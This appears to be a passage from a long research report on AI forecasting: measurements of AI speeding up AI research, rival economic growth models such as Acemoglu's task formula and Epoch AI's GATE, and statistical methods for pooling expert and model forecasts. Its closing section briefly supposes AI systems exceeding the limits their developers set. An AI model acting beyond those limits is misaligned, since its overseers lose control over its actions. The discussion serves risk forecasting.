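| Days of work by AI agents for each human working day in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 by mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from AI in a survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from the workers' own estimates |
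| Productivity gain from AI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times | Anthropic, from self-reports |
| Speed of improvement on well-defined tasks at Anthropic | about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | METR, from Anthropic's internal data |

The first six rows describe activity or perceived productivity, neither of which is the same as faster progress. Anthropic also acknowledges, in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that it used its own AI systems to rate how much work Claude led. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people spread themselves over the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same calculation, research would go twice as fast at a share of 50%, the threshold above which Sarma and colleagues would revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

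In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures count against this interpretation, because its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But more success on individual tasks does not necessarily mean that research as a whole has sped up, and OpenAI notes that computation grew over the same period and that human direction remains a bottleneck.

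Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine such evidence into one test. Full automation, with *r* above 1, is a special case of their condition, which also covers research that people and AI systems share:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The second factor is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. If the product of the three factors exceeds 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts the third factor at about 6.5. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to triple each year. For the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by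 at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimated a rise of about 9%, based on gains reported by engineers, which makes the loop roughly 60% as strong as needed.

They call this calibration very rough, and small changes in the inputs can change whether the loop sustains itself. Their survey of earlier work includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the 9% has been rising, so a loop that is too weak to sustain itself today may later do so.

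Even a measured acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold improvement. Further gains cannot raise the total improvement above 2-fold unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-defined tasks, where a temporary acceleration is most likely.

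Companies could narrow these uncertainties by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much research spending goes to running AI systems, even though AI systems contribute to their own improvement through this spending.

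## Economic impact: why models of the same technology disagree

Faster AI research changes the wider economy only once people put the results to use. Forecasts of that effect differ even more than forecasts of when capable AI will arrive. One well-known estimate adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over ten years, while another model, at its default settings, projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. The gap comes partly from the numbers forecasters put into their equations, but mostly from differences in the equations themselves.

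### The same formula with different inputs

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. He used a version of Hulten's theorem to forecast total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Under this theorem, if some tasks make up 5% of GDP and AI makes them 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same resources.

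Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the calculation into four factors:

$$\text{TFP gain over ten years} = E \times P \times S \times L$$

*E* is the share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect, and *P* is the share of those tasks for which AI will be worth its cost. *S* is the average saving in labour costs, and *L* is labour's share of the value produced, adjusted for exposure to AI. Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but changed three of his inputs.

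| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E*, tasks AI could affect | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| *P*, share where AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| *S*, saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| *L*, labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Acemoglu's published figure is 0.66%, which implies an average cost saving of 14.4% on the affected tasks, not the 15.4% in the table. Either way, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, compared with 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. Both estimates use the same equation, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from parameter uncertainty.

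The largest disagreement is over *E*. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up significantly. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar.

For *P*, both started from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would save American firms money on 23% of suitable tasks at current costs. Using that number for the whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead forecast the share by assuming that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises it to about 50% after ten years. A fall of 50% a year would raise it to 80%.

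The 27% saving is the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff. Acemoglu left out a 56% gain for programmers because the study had tested too narrow a task. Aghion and Bunel included it and reported an average of 40%, which is correct only if they used the 25% gain that customer service staff reached after a few months. With the 14% gain from the first month, the average is 37%.

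Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 percentage points a year, when all three disputed inputs take their lowest values, to 1.24, when all three take their highest. Both extremes are more plausible than they look, because all three inputs would probably rise together as AI became cheaper and more capable.

Other methods mostly give results within this range. Aghion and Bunel also looked at history and found that productivity growth rose by 1.3 points during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points during America's digital boom around 2000. These figures are for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. An OECD working paper, *Miracle or Myth*, adds adoption rates and links between industries to the task-based approach. It estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. For a 2026 talk announced by MS2Discovery,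 a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel used investment trends in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate for labour productivity is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

No choice of inputs could make Acemoglu's formula predict explosive growth. If AI could do every task at no cost, *E*, *P* and *S* would each be 1, and the gain would be 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The formula also covers only the production of goods and services. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channels, such as AI's effect on research, which could double productivity growth even under mild assumptions. Aghion and Bunel say their own estimate may be a lower bound for this reason, but that a few companies' control of data and computing power could hold growth back.

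### When output pays for more automation

*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, presents Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which has a different structure, based on a feedback loop. Society spends part of its output on chips and on research into better hardware and software. Developers use the extra computation to train AI systems that can do more tasks and to run "digital workers" that do them. Output rises, and some of the increase pays for more chips.

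With the default settings, the economy's output is

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}, \qquad T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*K* is capital, *A* is a constant, and *T* combines the amount *Tᵢ* of each labour task that people and digital workers complete. The parameter *ρ* is always negative, so plenty of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect. The default for *ρ* is −0.65, and users can set it as low as −5, which gives the strongest drag.

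The equations give a limit on how much partial automation can raise output. Suppose digital workers become unlimited in some share of tasks, while capital stays the same. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and if none do.

| Tasks automated | *ρ* = −0.65, people move | *ρ* = −0.65, nobody moves | *ρ* = −5, people move | *ρ* = −5, nobody moves |
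|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

An 80% rise over three years is growth of about 22% a year, even without new capital. This helps explain a result that surprised Potlogea and Ho (2025) in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In their default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% a year when AI has automated around 50–70%.

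Full automation also removes a limit on investment. Normally, as machines are added, there are eventually too few people to work with them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. If AI can do every task, society can build more labour as well as more capital, and doubling both doubles output.

### What stops the explosion

Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by adding three frictions. They made developers underestimate the returns to research by a factor of ten, gave investors a 50% chance that automation would stall at 30% of tasks, and prevented displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three in place, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

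That is a weaker test of robustness than it seems, because GATE assumes that enough computation will eventually automate every task. The investors in the simulation fear that automation will stall, but it never does, and the frictions only delay full automation.

Adjustment costs work in a similar way. If society spends as much on new capital in a year as its existing capital is worth, then under GATE's equation about 73% of the spending becomes usable capital and 27% is lost. (The paper's explanation of this setting puts the loss at around 70%, which does not follow from the equation.) This rule makes rapid expansion wasteful but still possible.

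Other assumptions do remove explosive growth. If AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, the table's first row shows the limits on the gain from abundant AI labour. With the strongest drag and no movement between tasks, even 90% automation raises output by only about a third. A fixed resource such as land also slows growth from accumulation. At the top of GATE's range for its importance, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital raises output only fivefold. GATE's default gives fixed resources no role.

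One of GATE's predictions has already failed. With its default settings, it predicts $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment that year and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Adding the research and investor frictions lowers the model's prediction only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that the model may be wrong. An error in the model seems more likely, since GATE assumes that a single planner directs the whole economy's investment and, by default, knows exactly how automation will unfold.

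The model's early dates depend on that investment, so they are not credible either. Potlogea and Ho themselves call 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. This failure is not evidence for or against the model's link between the share of tasks automated and growth. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch's own forecasts.

GATE omits some factors that would raise growth and others that would lower it. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth. It also assumes that software alone can replace people in physical work, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025). *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects most to the absence of regulatory, legal and social frictions, because these matter most if AI does not take off.

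### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put those frictions at the centre of their forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades. They distinguish three stages: invention, innovation (turning an invention into a useful product) and diffusion (the product's wide adoption). In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most progress in generative AI so far has been in invention.

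They also doubt that test scores show how useful AI is. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their argument, explains that the easiest tasks to score tend to be the least like professional work, which depends on context. Better tests could fix that problem, but they would not remove the limits on AI's power that lie outside the AI system. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says there are many such limits, and that an AI system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, Aghion and Bunel point out that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them.

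Electrification shows how such a lag can arise. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central rotating shaft. Productivity began to rise only in the 1910s, when wiring and small motors let owners place each machine where the work required it.

But forecasters who agree on the length of the lag will still predict different dates if they disagree about when it began. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's effect on productivity should appear in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the effect in the 2050s.

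Critics of the slow view point to how quickly customers have started paying for AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). But revenue is an imperfect measure of diffusion, because it can grow when AI systems generate more text per question and does not show what customers produce with that text.

A better reply is that the comparison with electricity may fail for more capable AI. An AI system that could do a whole remote job might fit into an existing company much as a new employee does, and new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start. Licensing, resolving liability and running physical experiments would still take time. How much the lag shrinks depends partly on what AI will be able to do. The two sides therefore cannot settle their disagreement about diffusion without also forecasting capabilities.

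### How a correct capability forecast can mislead

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

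A forecaster could be right about how much AI speeds up reading scans and still be wrong about whether employment of radiologists will rise or fall. Suppose AI makes reading three times as fast, and reading takes up a third of a radiologist's time. The whole job then takes 7/9 as long, so each radiologist can handle about 29% more patients. If demand for scans grows by 50%, hospitals need more radiologists than before.

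An economist can make the opposite mistake by treating AI's abilities as fixed. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, took estimates of cost savings from productivity studies published in 2023, which tested AI systems that are now obsolete. Their formula has no variable for improvements in AI, so someone has to raise the inputs by hand to account for them.

### What the evidence can distinguish

Data from 2025 and 2026 show that companies' use of AI is spreading faster than its financial benefits. The share of firms that reported using AI, in answer to the same US Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up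 AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

In software, some of the gains from AI may not carry through from coding to finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would speed up by about 30%. The result is a reason not to use savings on single tasks, as Acemoglu's formula does, to predict how much finished work a company will produce.

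Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread job displacement from AI, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That figure alone does not show whether the workers missing from those occupations found jobs elsewhere, and GATE's two assumptions about displaced workers differ on this point.

Together, these data are strong evidence against GATE's default path, which requires enormous investment and almost immediate growth. They help much less in distinguishing between the other models. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect rising adoption with little effect on profits, but this pattern also fits a small permanent effect like Acemoglu's and the delayed boom that Aghion and Bunel predict. Even a version of GATE with less investment and slower automation could produce this pattern for a time.

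National productivity statistics will not soon show which estimate is more accurate. After two years, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of about 0.14% and Aghion and Bunel's a gain of about 1.4%. A difference that small could have other causes, since American labour productivity growth has changed by similar amounts between past periods, from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007 and 1% in 2008–2017. After ten years the gap between the two estimates would be about six percentage points, which would be much harder to attribute to other causes.

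Companies that adopted AI early could provide an answer sooner. If their finished output keeps rising for years after adoption as they reorganise their work, the weak effects of 2026 probably reflect a lag. If output levels off while they use ever more AI, the tasks still done by humans are probably limiting it, and wider adoption would not produce the larger effects that some models forecast.

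## Combining models and expert judgements

Forecasters cannot yet tell which model of AI timelines is right, and they will need years of national statistics to distinguish between the rival economic models. They can combine the models instead of choosing one. To do this, they need a weight for each forecast and a rule for averaging, but the benefit depends mainly on whether the forecasts share the same errors.

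### A pool of published timelines

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI combined forecasts from five published models of when transformative AI or AGI would arrive. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be right.

| Forecasting model | View | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | inside | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
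| Semi-informative priors | outside | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | outside | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | outside | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | inside | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |

An inside-view model works out a date from the details of the technology, such as the price of computation. An outside-view model sets most of those details aside and asks how often comparable events have happened. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, for example, treat each past year of AI research as a failed attempt, and generalise a rule by the mathematician Laplace. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*k* and *n* years have failed, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

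$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+k-1}$$

Laplace's own rule sets *k* at 2. AI research had failed for 64 years between 1956 and 2020, so the rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too optimistic. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowers the 2036 estimate to 4%.

The phase-transition model counts how many times the world economy doubled between past changes in how people produce things, such as the Industrial Revolution. The insights model assumes researchers keep making major discoveries at a steady pace. All three outside-view models assign a lot of probability to dates centuries away, in case AI needs breakthroughs nobody has foreseen.

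The weighted pool has a median of 2089. About four-fifths of its probability by 2050 comes from biological anchors, so that model's errors, including its assumption of slow growth in algorithmic efficiency, carry over to the pool.

The staff also weighted five forecasts based on overall judgement, including a survey and forecasts from the website Metaculus and from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records. The medians of these forecasts ranged from 2039 to 2060. Their pooled median was 2045, earlier than the median of any of the five models. Epoch AI infers that people were using information that none of the models contained. The two pools overlap because one of the judgements is Cotra's updated forecast, which she derived from her own model.

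### Averaging 5% and 60%

Epoch AI used a different rule for each pool. It combined the models with a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$P = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

For the judgements it averaged the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Suppose two forecasts, 5% and 60%, have equal weight. The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 32.5%. The other rule averages the log odds. The odds are 1 to 19 and 3 to 2, and their natural logarithms are −2.94 and 0.41. These average −1.27, which corresponds to a probability of 22%.

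The rules differ most when one forecast is close to zero. If the 5% forecast falls to 0.1%, the linear pool drops only to 30%, but the log-odds pool drops below 4%.

A linear pool suits models if we treat them as rival descriptions of the world, one of which is true. Each weight is then the probability that a model's assumptions hold, and the weighted average of the models' forecasts is the overall probability. This works only if the weights cover every possibility. Cotra reserved 10% for the case where none of her anchors was right, but Epoch AI gave no weight to paths that none of the five models describes.

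A person's overall judgement differs from a single model's output because the person has already considered several models. Someone who answers 0.1% instead of 5% may well have a strong reason, and a log-odds pool gives their answer appropriate weight. It also handles new evidence consistently, because if everyone's odds triple, the pooled odds triple too. However, a model can give a probability near zero simply because it lacks a variable, and that omission would then dominate a log-odds pool.

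Epoch AI reports that its combined timelines are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. For 2050, however, the weights seem to matter more, judging by the published probabilities. With the average weights, the linear pool of the five models gives 29% and the log-odds pool 24%. (Epoch AI's own figure is 27% because it fitted smooth curves first.) With individual staff members' weights, the linear pool ranges from 16% to 41%. The pooling method may matter more for very late dates, where the models differ by centuries.

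### Disagreement as part of the uncertainty

When several models each give a distribution of dates, the variance of the linear pool has two parts:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_i w_i s_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (m_i - \bar m)^2$$

Here *mᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation of model *i*, and *m̄* is the weighted mean. The first sum is the variance within models and the second is the variance between them. For example, suppose two models have equal weight, one centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 5 years and the other on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. The average variance within the models is 125 and the variance between them is 100. The total is 225, so the pooled forecast has a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 15 years. An interval from either model alone would leave out the disagreement between the models, which accounts for 44% of the total variance.

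Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found a similar split among people in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Across all the survey's questions, roughly half of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range would therefore need to be about 1.4 times as wide to cover both.

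One question concerned the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median answer in 2025 was 60%. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave answers of about 30% and another quarter about 81%.

### Why more forecasts may add little

Averaging removes errors only if the forecasts err in different directions. Suppose *n* forecasts each have an error with variance *s*², and any two of the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average is

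$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding forecasts shrinks the second term but not the first. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, the bracket is 0.8 + 0.04, or 0.84, so averaging reduces the variance by only 16%. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it by 80%. The table shows the typical error of the average, in years, when each forecast alone has a typical error of 10 years.

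| Forecasts averaged | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

Nobody can measure *ρ* for AGI forecasts yet, because none of them can be checked against an outcome. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. But the forecasts have a lot in common. Cotra's six anchors used the same projections of spending, prices and efficiency, and the same few people chose the parameters for the AI Futures Project's three methods.

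### Equal weights and their limits

In practice, a plain average of forecasts often does as well as or better than an average with weights estimated from past errors, even when some forecasts are better than others. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute this to errors in the estimated weights.

The problem is worse when forecasts are highly correlated. For two unbiased forecasts with typical errors of 10 and 12 years and a correlation of 0.8, the best combination puts 92% of the weight on the better one and has an error variance of 100, compared with 109 for equal weights. Putting 92% on the worse forecast by mistake raises the variance to 137. Relative to equal weights, the possible loss is about three times the possible gain, and a short record makes the mistake likely. For AGI there is no record of outcomes, so Epoch AI's weights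 had to come from judgement.

An equally weighted average need not include every available forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting systems with professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament, where a score of zero means a tie. The average of all 274 systems scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26, too close to zero to distinguish from a tie. Weak forecasts can make an average worse even if their errors are not correlated. But such tournaments can identify the best forecasters because their questions resolve within months.

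A plain average also gives a large family of similar forecasts more weight than a small one. Suppose we add a sixth forecast, with independent errors, to the five in the example above. If all six have equal weight, the typical error falls from 9.2 years to 7.8. If the sixth gets half the weight, the error falls to 6.8. Adding 45 more forecasts like the first five instead would reduce it far less.

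Climate scientists have the same difficulty, because modelling centres borrow one another's code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped climate models by how similar their results were, and found that models from the same centre or with the same atmospheric component tended to fall together. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) then proposed a weight that accounts for this, in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*:

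$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

*Dᵢ* is the distance between a model's results and observations, and *Sᵢⱼ* is the distance between the results of two models. The two constants *σ* set how quickly the weights change with these distances. The numerator is larger for models that match observations more closely, and the denominator lowers the weight of models whose results resemble those of others. If two models are identical, *S* is zero and each gets half the weight it would have had alone, so together they count as one model.

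AI forecasters can rarely use the numerator, but they can borrow the denominator's principle of giving less weight to models that overlap, and count the AI Futures Project's three methods as little more than one. Similar results are an unreliable sign of overlap, since two models may also agree because both are right. Shared authors, data and equations are a better guide.

### Does agreement count as evidence?

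In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument that agreement between different models makes a result more credible. Every model of a complicated system has to simplify, so he proposed studying one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result all the models share probably does not depend on any one simplification.

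Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that agreement between models may reflect something the models share rather than a fact about the world. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true, but their agreement does not establish the result if they are all false or if nobody knows whether any is true. Levins replied that agreement helps distinguish conclusions that follow from the models' common core from those that depend on their simplifications. The core still needs independent support.

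Several of the six biological anchors imply that transformative AI is likely this century, so this conclusion does not depend on any single comparison with the brain. But all six anchors assume that computation is the main obstacle, and adding a seventh built on the same assumption would not support that assumption.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much the methods overlap. Suppose each of two methods gives an early date 80% of the time if AI is coming early, and 40% of the time if it isn't. Starting from even odds, one early result raises the probability of early AI to 67%. A second early result raises it to 80% if the methods are independent and leaves it at 67% if the second method always copies the first. If the second method copies half the time and is otherwise independent, the probability rises to 72%.

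Sarma and colleagues argue that a shift to earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and computation-based models strengthens the signal because these methods are independent. But they also warn about shared networks and incentives. Both claims can hold only if the methods are partly independent, as in the 72% case.

The timing of the shift suggests a good deal of overlap. In surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasts also tend to move after major releases. If everyone reacted to the same real event, their shifts are still evidence, but together they should count as about one piece of evidence. The trend is also less steady over a longer period. A 2012–13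 survey by Müller and Bostrom, which set a somewhat lower bar, already had a median of 2040.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes shows correlated errors more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI systems did much better than participants expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress most. Because both groups underestimated progress, averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. Correlated errors are therefore not in themselves a reason to expect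 AI later than forecasters predict.

### Surveys, a panel and Metaculus

People's answers should also be combined only if they answered the same question. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers included one question about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and another about when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first, yet the median forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap was wider in the 2022 survey, with medians of 2060 and 2164. Averaging the two 2023 medians would give a date in the early 2080s, which is not a forecast of either milestone.

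The definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the 2047 result with wording from the Müller and Bostrom survey, whose question referred only to "most human professions" and a typical human.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

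Headlines tend to omit the condition. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it looks, because the benchmark's problems change over time and, according to a note to the results, GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15.

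In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend, so their forecast may have added little to a plain extrapolation.

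The same experts expected AI systems to reach eight hours only by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so after 2026 each doubling would have to take more than two years. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, but medians calculated separately for each question can also form a sequence that no one on the panel believes.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Epoch AI recorded a Metaculus median of 2039 in October 2022. Metaculus's list of questions for July 2026 showed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting platform needs criteria that someone can check, which usually makes the target narrower and easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. This could explain part of the gap between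 Metaculus's 2032 and the expert panel's 2050.

A survey's median can shift because different people answered it, but a panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again. The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both 2025 and 2026. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Among all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so some individual forecasts changed much more than the average did.

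### When an average hides two camps

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 10% and the log-odds pool gives 1.7%, so the choice of rule changes the result about sixfold. Neither result matches either group's forecast.

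Epoch AI's pooled median of 2089 has the same weakness. Two of the five models have medians of 2064 or earlier and the other three have medians after 2100, so the pooled median falls in the gap between them.

For a single decision that cannot wait, a pooled probability may be enough. An insurer who has to set one premium would charge the same whether all the models give a 32.5% chance of a claim or half give 5% and half give 60%. The difference matters when the decision-maker can gather evidence first. Evidence that refutes one half of the models would move the divided forecast to 5% or 60%, so it is worth paying for before making an expensive commitment.

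A forecaster should not report an average alone when few forecasts lie near it, or when averaging the probabilities would lead to a different decision than averaging their log-odds. The forecaster can also report each group's probability, the number of people or models behind it, and the assumption that divides the groups.

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to look at the view of technological change behind each forecast rather than average forecasts as though they were independent data points. They describe three groups: "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s; "paradigm shift advocates", who think AGI needs new methods and give dates from the 2030s to after 2050; and "economic skeptics", who may accept either group's dates but expect the economy to change slowly. The first two groups could settle much of their dispute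 by watching whether larger systems generalise to unfamiliar problems, but the economic sceptics would learn little from this about how quickly companies will adopt AI.

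## Finding threats that a forecasting model leaves out

A pool of forecasts covers only the possibilities that at least one of its models contains. If every model assumes that AI systems stay within the limits their developers set, the pool will assign zero probability to a system exceeding them, however the models are weighted. Forecasters can still allow for what the models omit and search for omitted threats before one causes harm.

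### The chance that the argument is wrong

The formula from Ord and colleagues makes such an allowance. Let *c* be the forecaster's confidence that the model's argument is sound, *p* the model's own probability for an event, and *q* the event's probability if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then

$$P = c\,p + (1-c)\,q$$

A model can supply only the probability of an event given that the model is sound. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of a serious AI accident within a year. A forecaster is 80% confident that the model is sound, and thinks the chance would be 15% if it isn't. The overall chance is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 3.8%. Almost four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the model is flawed, so if the accident happened, the model was probably flawed.

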